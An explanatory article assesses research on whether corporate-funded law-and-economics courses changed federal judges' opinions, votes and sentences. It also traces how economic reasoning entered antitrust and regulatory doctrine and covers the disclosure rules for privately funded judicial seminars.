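The study circulated in drafts for almost a decade. A working paper came out in February 2022, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the article in February 2026. The table compares the working paper with the authors' October 2024 manuscript for the article. Unless noted otherwise, the effects are for judges who took the course at some point.

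| Outcome after the course | 2022 working paper | 2024 manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language, first six years | Up about a third of a standard deviation | Up 0.36 of a standard deviation |
| Economic language, whole career | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Votes against labor and environmental agencies | Up 14–16 points | Up 16–17 points |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | Up in the first six years, no clear effect over a career | Same pattern, with a warning about the small sample |
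| Antitrust votes | Some evidence of a more permissive approach | Mostly no clear effect |
| Chance of a prison sentence | Up about 4–6 points | Up 6 points |
| Length of sentence | Up at least 13 percent | Up about 20 percent |
| Length after *Booker* (2005), against judges who never attended | About 10 months longer | Not among the main results |

The estimates for language, agencies and prison were largely consistent between the two versions. For sentence length, the earlier figure of 13 percent was the minimum across several calculations, while the later figure of 20 percent comes from a single calculation with a different statistical model. The increase therefore does not mean that the effect grew.

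The abstracts changed more. In the 2022 abstract, Ash and colleagues wrote that judges who had taken the course issued more conservative decisions in economic cases and favored laxer antitrust enforcement. They left both claims out of the 2026 abstract, kept the findings on language, regulatory agencies and criminal sentences, and added that economics was "especially effective in persuading judges."

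### Economic language in opinions

To measure economic language, the researchers started with a list of terms that law professor Robert Ellickson had used to identify law-and-economics articles, including "externality", "transaction costs", "deterrence" and "Chicago School". Judges seldom use these terms, so most opinions score zero on a simple count.

They used word embeddings instead. A program processes a large body of text and gives each word a position, so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. "Economics", for example, is closer to "markets" than to "constitution". An opinion's score is its closeness to the economic terms on the list. The method can therefore detect economic writing that uses none of the listed terms, but it can also pick up words such as "capital", "costs" and "benefits" when lawyers use them for other purposes. Random assignment of cases limits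 that problem, because trained judges should not get more cases about, say, welfare benefits than other judges do.

In the six years after the course, a judge's score rose by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move an average opinion to about the 64th percentile. Soon after attending, a judge named Williams put a diagram of marginal and average cost curves in an opinion. But judges' use of statistical language did not rise and may have fallen. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who attended while she was an appeals judge, did later thank Manne, though, for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses."

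The course's effect on judges' use of economic language was largest before 1987, at almost half a standard deviation, and was close to zero over a judge's whole career. In the 2022 paper, Ash and colleagues suggest that other judges caught up as economic language spread through law schools, clerks and colleagues. That would fit the larger early effect, but the estimates cannot rule out that the trained judges drifted back to their old habits. If the researchers are right, the course brought forward by some years a change in judicial vocabulary that was coming anyway. The effect on language disappears when the comparison group also includes judges who never took the course.

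The study gives each judge's year equal weight, however many cases the judge decided. If every case counts equally instead, neither the language result nor the one on regulatory agencies holds up. The researchers say this is partly because the course mainly affected language early on, when courts published fewer opinions. They also show that both results hold when they cap the most extreme weights. Still, readers who think cases matter more than judge-years have reason to be less impressed.

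### Votes against regulatory agencies

Early law-and-economics scholars often criticized labor and environmental regulation, so the course might be expected to affect rulings in these areas. The researchers recorded whether appeals judges voted against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or against labor agencies such as the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections. Judges voted against these agencies about 16 percentage points more often after the course. When the 2022 paper includes judges who never attended, the effect falls to about 10 points but remains statistically significant.

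In a 1993 case, for example, the EPA wanted local companies to pay for a new water supply after groundwater contamination. Judge E. Grady Jolly, who had taken the course, rejected the plan as "arbitrary and capricious" and objected to the agency's "unrestrained spending discretion". He later credited Manne's courses with giving him "a sound theoretical and rational structure" for his decisions. But a skeptical judge could have written the same opinion without taking the course, so the comparison across many judges is better evidence of the course's effect than any one case.

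The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. According to the manuscript's summary statistics, 87 percent of the votes in this sample went against the agency. A 16-point rise from near that level would mean that trained judges almost never sided with an agency. In 2018, The Intercept reported that an earlier draft had found an effect of about 5 points, which would be easier to reconcile with the 87 percent figure.

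There is also some sign that attendees were already moving toward voting against agencies in the three years before they took the course. This earlier trend disappears in several versions of the analysis, such as when each judge is allowed a separate trend, but the jump after the course remains. The researchers attribute the earlier trend partly to gaps in the data, since few judges hear a labor or environmental case every year. Still, they concede that some judges may already have been moving in a conservative direction and that the course reinforced it.

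The 2022 paper reports that the effect on agency cases came mainly from judges appointed by Democratic presidents and was largest among those who had been relatively liberal. This suggests that the course did more than give conservatives better arguments for what they already believed. Some of the pattern could be chance, however, because a judge who happened to side with agencies unusually often for a few years would tend to move back toward the average even without the course.

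### Conservative votes and antitrust

The claim about conservative votes in general rests on much less data, from a database that covers only about 5 percent of appeals cases. Researchers labeled the votes by hand as liberal, conservative or neither. The short-run estimate for economic cases comes from about 800 votes. Over whole careers, the effect in those cases is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In other cases, such as civil rights and criminal appeals, the effect is close to zero in both the short and long run.

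In 2022 the researchers also acknowledged that an earlier trend might explain the result. Adding a separate trend for each judge weakened this finding, though it strengthened the one on agencies. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The working paper scored votes from −1 for liberal to +1 for conservative, so its short-run estimate of 0.304 equals about 15 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. The 2024 manuscript reports the same estimate as 30 percentage points, which looks like a mistake unless the scoring changed.

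The study also uses these votes to estimate how much of the judiciary's move to the right the course could explain. The estimate was 28 to 42 percent in the 2018 draft, as reported by The Intercept, between a quarter and a third in the 2022 paper, and 10 percent in the 2024 manuscript. The latest calculation multiplies an effect of 0.05 by the 40 percent of appeals judges who attended, which gives 0.02, and divides that by a total shift of 0.2. But the 0.05 is the long-run estimate, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its margin of error runs from about −0.09 to 0.19, so the course could explain none of the shift or more than a third of it, and the 10 percent is best treated as an illustration.

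Antitrust was the subject Manne had stressed to companies, and it has some of the weakest evidence. Law students read the cases and coded whether each decision favored stronger or weaker enforcement. Only about 100 cases fell within six years of a judge's attendance. Over whole careers, the 2022 paper had 656 votes by attendees. Its estimates ranged from 13 to 31 points toward weaker enforcement, depending on the controls, and the lowest was not statistically significant. The later manuscript describes the results as mostly noisy and null. The sample is too small to tell whether the course changed how judges decided antitrust cases, though it may well have. The 2022 paper suggested studying the much larger number of antitrust cases that trial judges decide.

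The researchers also stopped claiming that the ideas spread from one judge to another. Ash, Chen and Naidu reported in their 2019 draft that untrained judges used more economic language after sitting with trained ones. When they tested this again for the 2024 manuscript, they found little evidence for it. They do give a suggestive example from 1981, in which Judge Irving Kaufman, who had not attended the course, wrote a long explanation of marginal cost while sitting with a colleague who had. But Kaufman could equally have learned about marginal cost from the lawyers' briefs or from the article he cited.

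### Prison sentences

The finding on criminal sentences surprised the researchers most. In federal trial courts, the chance that a defendant went to prison rose by about 6 percentage points after the judge took the course (the overall average was 44 percent). Unlike the results on language and agencies, this result does not depend on how the study weights cases. In the 2022 paper, the estimated increase is between 2 and 4 points when all judges are included, and the lower figure is not statistically significant. That paper also reports that Republican appointees accounted for most of the change in criminal cases.

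Sentence lengths also rose, by about 20 percent in the 2024 manuscript, but that estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Judges had limited control over sentence length in these years because federal sentencing guidelines were mandatory.

The timing of attendance is a particular problem for the sentencing results. The data begin in 1992, so the comparison relies mostly on judges who took the course in the 1990s. By then the course no longer had a waiting list, which had been the best reason to think that the year a judge attended was partly accidental. No trend is visible in the years before attendance, but a formal test could not rule one out.

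In 2005 the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* gave judges more freedom to depart from the sentencing guidelines. If the course had made judges more severe, the difference between trained and untrained judges should have grown after the decision. Ash and colleagues tested this in 2022 with sentences from 1999 to 2011. Before *Booker*, trained and untrained judges in the same courthouses imposed sentences of similar length. Afterward, trained judges gave sentences about 10 months longer. The two groups were equally likely to send defendants to prison, but about 89 percent of defendants in this data received a prison sentence, which left little room for a difference.

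This result depends on comparing attendees with judges who never attended, a group the researchers leave out of their main analysis as a poor match. They had to use that group here because the course ended in 1998, so by the time of this test every judge had either attended or never would. Attendees were older and somewhat more often Republican appointees, and such judges might have used their new freedom differently even without the course. The result held when the researchers adjusted for recorded differences in background, including the party of the appointing president, but they could not adjust for unrecorded beliefs about punishment. Ash and colleagues featured the claim in their 2017 abstract, describing the sentences as 20 percent, or 10 months, longer. It is no longer among the main results in their 2024 manuscript.

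It is also unclear how an economics course would have produced harsher sentences. The 2022 paper says the material on crime followed deterrence theory and Becker's model, which does not necessarily favor long prison terms. The 2024 manuscript says the curriculum did not emphasize criminal law.

The researchers see a clue in drug cases, where Friedman's lectures on legalization might have made judges more lenient. In the 2024 manuscript, the chance of prison rises by 8 percentage points for other crimes and by a statistically insignificant 5 points for drug crimes, but that difference is well within the margin of error. The *Booker* comparison shows a clearer difference, with longer sentences for other crimes and no increase for drug crimes, but its weakness is that it uses judges who never attended.

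### Better tools or persuasion

The results fit two accounts of what the judges took from the course. They may have learned to foresee the effects of their rulings and so made better decisions, or they may have absorbed their teachers' free-market outlook. Both accounts predict more economic language and, assuming there was too much regulation to begin with, more votes against regulators.

A September 2025 article on Econlib, a website that promotes free-market economics, takes the first view, arguing that the classes helped judges understand expert testimony and so improved their rulings. Its author discloses having taken part in a program for economists run by the same center. The argument is reasonable, but Ash and colleagues did not measure whether rulings were correct, and the indirect evidence they examined is weak. Other judges did not cite attendees' opinions more often after the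 course. Trial judges who attended were more likely to be promoted to an appeals court, but only under Republican presidents, which could reflect political sympathy as easily as skill.

Better evidence for the first view comes from antitrust. In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (2011), Michael Baye and Joshua Wright found that in simpler cases, the losing side appealed less often when the judge had basic economic training. When the economic evidence was complex, the training made no clear difference. That is what one would expect if two weeks of classes taught judges only the basics.

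Fewer appeals do not prove better decisions, though. A losing party decides whether to appeal by weighing the cost against the chance of winning. It may give up because the opinion is sound, or because the appeals judges have taken the same course and are likely to uphold it. If trained judges ruled more often for large companies, the losers would more often be small firms that could not afford to appeal. Ash and colleagues describe the finding in one place as fewer appeals and in another as fewer reversals, but a reversal would be stronger evidence of a mistake than an appeal.

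The second account is more convincing if "persuasion" does not mean party loyalty. Democratic appointees attended in large numbers, praised the course and accounted for most of the change in agency cases. Attendees' votes in other kinds of appeals did not become clearly more conservative. Lobbying does not explain all the results either. The donors might have welcomed votes against the EPA, but they had little reason to care how long burglars or forgers spent in prison. Gratitude for a free stay at a resort could have made judges more receptive, and the center later sent them mailings and invitations to further events. The study cannot separate these effects from those of the classes.

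Judge Robert Carter regarded himself as a social progressive and thought that the economists at the course had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy". He still went back for two more programs. He wrote that his views had not changed, but that he now measured the cost of a social good against the gain. This lesson was useful, but it could also make a judge more skeptical of regulation without changing the judge's values, because the costs of a rule to a company are often easier to put in money than its benefits to workers or the public.

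A 1983 union case shows how the same economic evidence can support opposite conclusions. The National Labor Relations Board had ordered Conair, a manufacturer, to bargain with a union that had lost an election in which the company broke the law. Ginsburg, who had attended the course the year before, voted with Scalia to overturn the order. Her opinion relied mostly on the statute, but it also cited a chapter from an economics dissertation showing that unions usually lose elections even when employers do not oppose them, so the board could not assume that most workers had wanted this union. Judge Patricia Wald dissented, pointing out that the same chapter also found that employer opposition reduces support for unions. President Carter had appointed both women, and only Ginsburg had taken the course, but Scalia voted with her without having taken it.

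Ash and colleagues use a model from the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow to explain how honest teaching can still push judges one way. Suppose that 30 of every 100 regulations do more harm than good, and that a judge will strike one down only if it is at least 50 percent likely to be harmful. Without further information, the judge upholds all 100 and makes 30 mistakes. Now an economist offers a method that flags all 30 harmful regulations, but also 30 of the 70 good ones. The judge knows exactly how the method works. Since half of the flagged regulations are harmful, the judge strikes down all 60. The judge still makes 30 mistakes, but now by striking down good regulations instead of upholding harmful ones.

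In this example, the choice of method influences the judge, even though nobody lies and the judge is not naive. Manne made similar choices when he decided which subjects to teach and who would teach them. The economics was mostly mainstream for the 1970s, which helped make it credible, but he could still leave out the parts that supported more regulation.

In 2022 the researchers said they could not rule out either account and that both might be at work. They also concluded that the course's ideas had mattered more than its analytical tools, since judges picked up the concepts of economics but not the statistics. That seems right. The judges probably did learn something, but selectively enough to move their votes in a direction the donors would have liked. Whether their decisions also improved is unknown, because nobody has measured it except through rough signs such as appeals.

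The claim in the 2026 abstract that economics was "especially effective" goes further than the evidence, because the study did not compare the course with one on another subject. Two weeks of moral philosophy or legal history, with equally famous teachers and the same hotel, might have changed judges' votes just as much. Economics has an obvious appeal for generalist judges, who must rule on dozens of subjects and could apply one method to all of them. As Naidu told The Intercept, "Lots of domains of the law were a hot mess," and economics offered a principle for organizing them.

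Studying another economics course could also help distinguish learning from persuasion. Naidu thinks a law and economics course taught in 2018 would have led judges to different policy views, because economists had by then become more worried about the power of large firms. If judges who took such a course became tougher on mergers, that would suggest that Manne's course influenced judges more through its choice of material than through general training in economic reasoning.

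## How economic reasoning entered court doctrine

Economic reasoning has changed American court doctrine most in antitrust. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract "in restraint of trade". Because nearly every contract restrains somebody, courts have had to decide which restraints are illegal. Some practices, such as price-fixing among competitors, are illegal per se, so the defendant may not argue that they did no harm. For most others, courts apply the rule of reason, under which a judge or jury weighs all the circumstances and asks whether the practice harmed competition. Plaintiffs seldom win these cases. The law professor Michael Carrier reviewed 222 of them from 1999 to 2009 and found that courts dismissed 97 percent because the plaintiff had not shown harm to competition.

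Between 1977 and 2007, the Supreme Court stopped treating most restrictions that manufacturers place on their dealers as per se illegal and began judging them under the rule of reason.

### Bicycles and televisions

Schwinn, a leading bicycle maker, let its distributors sell only in their own territories and only to approved shops. In *United States v. Arnold, Schwinn & Co.* (1967), the Court held that once a manufacturer has sold its goods, any attempt to limit where or to whom a dealer resells them is illegal per se. If the manufacturer still owned the goods and the dealer acted as its agent, the rule of reason applied. About three-quarters of Schwinn's sales went through distributors who never owned the bicycles, so the same territorial limits were legal for most of its sales and illegal for the rest.

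The case that ended this rule was a dispute between Sylvania, a television maker, and Continental T.V., one of its most successful dealers. In 1962, when Sylvania had only 1 to 2 percent of national sales, it began to license a limited number of shops, each of which could sell its sets only from an agreed address. By 1965 its share had reached about 5 percent. That year it decided to license another San Francisco shop about a mile from Continental. Continental canceled a large order and asked to open a store in Sacramento. When Sylvania refused, Continental started moving sets there anyway, and Sylvania ended the franchise. Continental sued. The trial judge followed *Schwinn* and told the jury that it did not matter whether the restriction was reasonable. The jury awarded $591,505, which the law tripled to nearly $1.8 million.

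The full Ninth Circuit reversed that judgment in *GTE Sylvania Incorporated v. Continental T.V., Inc.* (1976), finding Sylvania's restriction less harmful than Schwinn's. The Supreme Court could have affirmed on that ground, but Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion in *Continental T. V., Inc. v. GTE Sylvania Inc.* (1977) overruled *Schwinn*. Powell distinguished competition between brands, which he called the primary concern of antitrust law, from competition between dealers in the same brand. A restriction could reduce competition between dealers while making the brand a stronger competitor.

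The main reason was the free-rider problem. Suppose one shop spends $30 per television on a showroom and trained staff, and charges $430. A nearby discounter offers no service and charges $405. Customers can study the set in the showroom and then buy it from the discounter. If enough of them do, the first shop closes its showroom, and a small brand that needs demonstrations to win buyers from RCA loses sales. Limiting the number of dealers in an area helps a shop recover what it spends. Powell cited a 1975 article by Posner for this argument and pointed readers to Paul Samuelson's economics textbook. He also cited Robert Bork, a Yale law professor, who had argued that manufacturers want as much competition among their dealers as efficient distribution allows, because a manufacturer gains nothing from a dealer's high markup unless the dealer does something useful with it.

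After *Sylvania*, a plaintiff challenging this kind of restriction had to prove that it harmed competition. Powell wrote that courts had to base any departure from the rule of reason on "demonstrable economic effect", not "formalistic line drawing".

Powell also rejected an older view of the Sherman Act's purpose. Judge James Browning's dissent in *GTE Sylvania Incorporated v. Continental T.V., Inc.* had argued that Congress meant to protect the right of independent businesses to make their own competitive decisions. Powell replied that a policy "divorced from market considerations would lack any objective benchmarks". Justice Byron White agreed that Sylvania should win, citing its small market share, but he thought that *Schwinn* had rested on the same concern for dealers' freedom. If White was right, Powell changed the purpose of the old rule as well as correcting the economics behind it.

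### The consumer welfare standard

Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the new purpose a name in *Reiter v. Sonotone Corp.* (1979). The plaintiff had bought a hearing aid and alleged that antitrust violations had raised its price. The law let people sue if a violation injured them in their "business or property", and the manufacturers argued that this excluded ordinary shoppers. The Court ruled for the shoppers. In passing, Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the debates in Congress suggested that it had designed the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription", a phrase he took from Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox*, published the year before. Many people now associate the phrase with weak enforcement, although the decision that brought it into Supreme Court doctrine let more people sue.

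Under the consumer welfare standard, courts judge a business practice by its effects on buyers, chiefly through price, output and quality, rather than its effects on small firms or the concentration of political power. Orbach (2010) argues in *The Antitrust Consumer Welfare Paradox* that courts adopted the phrase "consumer welfare" without working out what it meant. It could mean consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, or total surplus, which also includes sellers' gains.

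Whether a court counts total surplus or only consumer surplus can decide a merger case. Suppose that competing firms make a product for $10 a unit and sell 100 units at that price. A merger cuts the cost to $8 but lets the merged firm charge $11, and sales fall to 90. Buyers lose about $95, which is an extra dollar on each of the 90 units they still buy plus about $5 on the 10 they no longer buy. The firm gains $3 on each of the 90 units, or $270. Total surplus rises by about $175, so a court that counted total surplus would allow the merger, but a court that counted only consumer surplus would block it.

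According to Orbach, Bork used the word "consumer" but meant something closer to total surplus. *The Tempting of Antitrust* lists this among the leading criticisms of Bork, along with the charge that he misread congressional debates to reach a result he favored. Defenders of the consumer welfare standard answer that it made the law workable. *The Goals of Antitrust* (2021) credits it with restoring coherence to antitrust and making decisions more predictable.

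The Court has never defined "consumer welfare", and The Sling's *What Does the Supreme Court Have to Say About Consumer Welfare?* argues that the Court has used the term haphazardly. The article contrasts this with *Brown Shoe* (1962), in which the Court carefully reviewed the legislative history of the merger law and concluded that Congress had accepted "occasional higher costs and prices" to protect small, locally owned businesses. This is a good argument about what Congress wanted, but it tells us less about what judges now do, because an opinion can apply the standard almost without naming it.

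### Minimum prices and *Leegin*

*Sylvania* left one strict rule in place. Under *Dr. Miles* (1911), it was illegal per se for a manufacturer and its dealers to agree on a minimum retail price. The Court had relied on an old common-law rule against limiting an owner's freedom to sell, citing a treatise from 1628. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *Leegin v. PSKS* (2007) argues that the economic case against such agreements was never strong. In 1988 the Court relied on *Sylvania* to confine the per se rule for dealer restrictions to agreements on "price or price levels".

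The case that overturned *Dr. Miles* involved Leegin, a company that sold belts and accessories under the Brighton name, mostly through small boutiques. It refused to supply shops that sold below its suggested prices. When Leegin discovered in 2002 that Kay's Kloset, a Texas store that had once earned 40 to 50 percent of its profits from Brighton, was selling the whole line at 20 percent off, it stopped supplying the store. At trial the judge would not let Leegin's economist testify, because under *Dr. Miles* any benefits of the policy were irrelevant. Leegin lost and, with damages tripled and costs added, owed almost $4 million.

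The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Dr. Miles* by five votes to four in *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007). Justice Anthony Kennedy applied the free-rider argument to prices, reasoning that shops have to compete on service if they cannot undercut one another. He cited Bork, Posner, Easterbrook and a brief by a group of economists. He also acknowledged that minimum prices can help manufacturers or retailers run a cartel. Courts must therefore consider how many manufacturers in an industry use minimum prices, whether the retailers demanded them, and whether the firms involved have market power.

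Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent accepted much of the economics. He agreed that minimum prices sometimes help consumers but asked how often, and found no consensus among economists. The Justice Department had told Congress in 1975 that state laws permitting minimum prices raised prices by 19 to 27 percent. Breyer also objected that law, "unlike economics, is an administrative system". He argued that judges and juries would make serious mistakes applying complicated tests, so a simple ban might work better even if it caught some harmless agreements.

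Kennedy's majority opinion and Breyer's dissent both cited a 1983 report by an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Kennedy cited its finding that efficient uses of minimum prices were not rare, and Breyer cited its finding that the practice usually raised prices. The findings are compatible, since better service can cost more. Kennedy acknowledged that the evidence was limited. Economic theory had shown that a total ban would sometimes do harm, but nobody had measured whether replacing the ban would do more good than harm, and the majority resolved that uncertainty in favor of manufacturers.

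### What the dates rule out

The judges' course and the Olin grants cannot have started this change. Manne taught his first class of judges in 1976. Olin began funding law and economics in 1977 and made its large grants to law schools in the 1980s. The Court heard *Sylvania* in February 1977, and the work by Bork and Posner that Powell cited had appeared in 1966 and 1975. Klein (2021) traces the free-rider argument to a 1960 article by the economist Lester Telser and finds similar reasoning in articles from 1938 and 1916.

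Earlier private money is harder to rule out as an influence. The Volker Fund, a foundation in Kansas City, paid for an antitrust research project at the University of Chicago's law school in the 1950s, and Bork worked on it as a young researcher. Manne had also been teaching economics to law professors since 1971.

But *Schwinn* also had critics outside Chicago. Powell quoted a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division who called the decision "an exercise in barren formalism". Lower courts had spent ten years inventing exceptions to it. Even the economist William Comanor, whom Powell described as the leading critic of dealer restrictions, thought it made no economic sense to base the rule on who owned the goods. Posner himself had argued *Schwinn* for the government in 1967 before turning against the result.

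The simplest explanation for the timing is that the Court had new members. Of the five justices who voted to overrule *Schwinn*, four had joined the Court since 1967, and the fifth, Potter Stewart, had dissented in that case. White and William Brennan, the only remaining members of the *Schwinn* majority, did not vote to overrule it. The scholarship provided reasons for the new majority's decision, but presidents had appointed the justices who found those reasons convincing.

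### How the change spread

Donors may have had more influence on what happened next. *Sylvania* required trial judges to assess the economic effects of business practices. Few had any training for this, and Manne's course offered some. The course had more applicants than places from 1977, the year of the decision, though the timing may be a coincidence. If the decision did increase demand for the course, then doctrine and training influenced each other. Estimates of the course's effect on antitrust votes are too uncertain to settle the question.

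Economic reasoning also entered doctrine through President Reagan's appointments of Posner to the Seventh Circuit in 1981, Bork to the D.C. Circuit in 1982 and Easterbrook to the Seventh Circuit in 1985. In *Valley Liquors v. Renfield Importers* (1982), Posner held that a plaintiff challenging dealer restrictions must first show that the manufacturer has significant market power. In *Rothery Storage v. Atlas Van Lines* (1986), Bork used the free-rider argument to uphold a moving company's rules for its agents, noting that the company had only about 6 percent of the market. These opinions turned an open-ended inquiry into a test that most plaintiffs fail. Posner and Bork did not need Manne's course, and both were well known before Olin's large grants began. But their rulings bound only their own circuits, while the course reached judges across the country.

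The federal agencies also changed their position. In 1975 the Justice Department and the FTC urged Congress to repeal the law that let states permit minimum prices. In 2007 both asked the Court to abandon the per se rule. The Justice Department's brief in *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* cited Telser and Posner. Kennedy treated the agencies' position as a significant reason to overrule *Dr. Miles*. Agency economists had also supplied some of the evidence, including the 1983 report that both sides quoted.

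Economists who testify as experts probably did the most to make the change permanent. The trial judge in *Leegin* could exclude the company's economist only because the old rule made the testimony irrelevant. Under the rule of reason, each side needs an economist and pays for one, so the demand would continue even if every foundation stopped funding law and economics.

Clerks may also have introduced judges to economic reasoning, since many had studied economics at law school. Ash and colleagues cite research finding that changes in the ideology of a Supreme Court justice's clerks sometimes shift the justice's votes. However, that research concerns political ideology and does not show that clerks brought economic ideas with them.

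It is also hard to tell whether economics changes judges' minds or attracts judges who already agree with its usual conclusions. The economist Siying Cao measured economic reasoning in opinions using two-word phrases typical of economics textbooks but not of law students' study guides. The headline of ProMarket's *Judges Who Use Economic Reasoning in Court Decisions Rule in Favor of Business More Often* (2020) describes a correlation, but a judge who already sympathized with business might also find economic arguments more appealing.

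The justices in *Leegin* did not split by whether they had attended Manne's course. Ginsburg, who had, joined Breyer's dissent, while Scalia, who had not, voted with the majority. John Paul Stevens had voted to overrule *Schwinn* in 1977 but dissented in *Leegin* in 2007. The donors' programs most likely helped more lawyers and judges become comfortable with arguments that the Supreme Court had already accepted. That could have made *Sylvania* harder to reverse and *Leegin* easier to reach, but nobody has measured by how much.

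### Costs and benefits of regulation

In regulation, the White House adopted economic analysis before the courts did. Reagan's Executive Order 12291, signed in February 1981, barred agencies, as far as the law allowed, from issuing a rule unless its benefits to society outweighed its costs. White House staff reviewed the agencies' drafts. The order gave nobody a right to sue, so judges could not enforce it.

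Judges dealt with cost-benefit analysis by interpreting statutes. Stephenson (2009) points out that many statutes are unclear about whether an agency must weigh costs against benefits, so judges have to decide whether a statute requires, forbids or permits it.

The D.C. Circuit took a demanding approach in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011). The Securities and Exchange Commission had required companies to include candidates nominated by large, long-term shareholders in the voting materials for board elections. By statute, the commission had to consider a rule's effects on "efficiency, competition, and capital formation", but the statute did not mention cost-benefit analysis. Judge Douglas Ginsburg struck the rule down, finding that the commission had presented its costs and benefits "inconsistently and opportunistically" and had failed to estimate costs it could have estimated. Ginsburg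 had run the White House office that reviewed regulations under Reagan's order, so in this case too an appointment brought cost-benefit analysis into the courts.

The Supreme Court was more cautious in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). Congress had told the EPA to regulate hazardous emissions from power plants if this was "appropriate and necessary". The agency decided to regulate without considering cost. It later estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year, against $4 million to $6 million in measurable benefits from reducing the hazardous pollutants themselves. Cuts in other pollutants raised the estimated benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. Scalia, writing for a majority of five, held that the agency should have considered cost before deciding to regulate, but he did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis. The four dissenters agreed that the agency could not ignore cost, but thought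 it was enough to consider it when setting the emission limits.

The wording of a statute can still rule out cost-benefit analysis. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), Scalia wrote for a unanimous Court that the Clean Air Act bars the EPA from considering costs when it sets national air-quality standards.

### Where economics gained less ground

Negligence law has changed much less than antitrust. Law schools routinely teach the Hand formula, but jurors rarely hear it. Under California's standard instruction, for example, jurors ask what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. The instruction does not mention multiplying a probability by a loss. Jurors may weigh costs and risks anyway, but the law does not require them to use the economists' method.

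Contract law has a similar gap between theory and doctrine. Suppose a seller agrees to sell Ann a machine for $100. It is worth $120 to her, but before she pays, Ben offers $150. The seller can break the contract, sell to Ben, pay Ann the $20 she would have gained and keep $130. Ann is no worse off, and the machine goes to the person who values it most. Economists call this efficient breach. Courts generally award damages that permit it, but they did so long before the theory explaining the rule appeared around 1969.

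The Supreme Court has declined to follow that logic in at least one case. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), Nebraska had taken more than its agreed share of a river's water, which was worth more to its farmers than to farmers in Kansas. The Court ordered Nebraska to pay $3.7 million for Kansas's losses and another $1.8 million of its own gains, to discourage another breach. The agreement had the force of federal law, so the decision may not extend to ordinary contracts.

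Who makes the law partly explains the difference. Federal judges largely shape antitrust doctrine because Congress left the Sherman Act vague. State courts control most of negligence and contract law, and federal judges must follow their rules in such cases. Reformers could change antitrust law for the whole country by persuading a few Supreme Court justices, but they would need to persuade the courts of fifty states to do the same for negligence and contract law.

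Counts of economic terms also suggest that economics spread further among professors than among judges. Ash and colleagues cite Ellickson's *Trends in Legal Scholarship* (2000) for the growing importance of law and economics in law reviews. Citing Clarke and Kozinski's *Does Law and Economics Help Decide Cases?* (2019), they report that economic terms became more common in judicial opinions in the 1970s and were most prominent in the 1980s. Clarke and Kozinski answer the question in their title with "less often than you might think." They find little evidence that today's judges use concepts such as "efficiency" and "incentives" more than earlier judges did, which is consistent with a rise that ended in the 1980s.

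They also find that judges cite Coase's "The Problem of Social Cost", the most cited article among legal academics, much less than doctrinal articles that scholars have largely ignored. They argue this is because a judge needs a reason to decide the case at hand, and a theory that the common law tends toward efficiency rarely supplies one. Alex Kozinski knew the problem from experience as an appeals judge. In 1990 he wrote that an antitrust case, like all antitrust cases, "must make economic sense".

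These counts miss influence outside the courtroom. Ulen (2015) argues that it is better to look at the advice that lawyers trained in economics give their clients. For example, a company that redesigns its dealer contracts after *Leegin* may never appear in a court opinion.

### The antitrust dispute since 2017

The consensus on consumer welfare weakened after 2017, when Lina Khan, then a law student, argued in an article about Amazon that low prices could hide a dangerous concentration of power. Khan led the FTC from 2021 to 2025. In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department issued merger guidelines that gave more weight to market shares, and Khan's Republican successor kept them in February 2025. But the Supreme Court has not overruled *Sylvania* or *Leegin*.

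The main alternative to the consumer welfare standard would have courts protect the competitive process itself, on the view that Congress already decided that competition serves its goals. Glick, Lozada and Bush (2026), in *The Consumer Welfare Standard and the Protect Competition Standard*, give the example of a company that reduces competition by excluding its rivals. That would be enough to establish a violation under the alternative, but the consumer welfare standard would still let the company defend itself by showing that output rose and prices fell. Glick, Lozada and Bush think the two standards overlap more than supporters of either admit, and that judges could enforce the law strictly or leniently under both.

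Glick and colleagues still describe consumer welfare as arguably the leading standard among practitioners. Glick acknowledges support for their paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, which the financier George Soros helped to found. Private money now funds scholarship both challenging and defending the Chicago approach.

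## Rules and disputes over private courses for judges

A federal judge may let a private group pay for a week of classes at a resort if the group has disclosed its funders and the judge reports the trip. These rules took effect in 2007, nine years after the Manne institute's last session.

Critics had asked for similar rules since 1980, when the *Washington Post* named the companies that paid for Manne's center. In 2000 Community Rights Counsel, a public-interest law firm in Washington, published *Nothing for Free*, which found that more than 230 federal judges had traveled to resort seminars between 1992 and 1998 at the expense of companies and foundations with an interest in environmental cases. The firm said that some judges went while related cases were pending in their courts, and it pointed to a few who ruled the sponsors' way afterward. A few selected rulings can't show that a seminar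 changed anyone's mind. The before-and-after comparison by Ash and colleagues is much better evidence, but it came almost two decades later.

Manne's side replied that donors could not choose which judges attended and that the course should seldom change the result of a case. Defenders of such seminars also point out that judges listen to one-sided arguments as part of their job, though in court someone also argues the other side.

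### What judges may accept and must disclose

The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, adopted the main rule in September 2006. The rule, found in the conference's *Guide to Judiciary Policy*, applies when a private group offers to pay for a judge's travel, food or lodging at a program meant largely to educate judges. If the offer is worth more than the current threshold, which U.S. Courts gives as $525, the group must tell the courts' administrative office the program's title, dates, location, topics, speakers and supporters. Before accepting, the judge must check that the group has done this. The judge must also file a report within 30 days of the program's end. Both filings stay online for three years.

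Universities have to comply. Bar associations, associations of judges and the National Judicial College, a school for judges in Nevada, are exempt.

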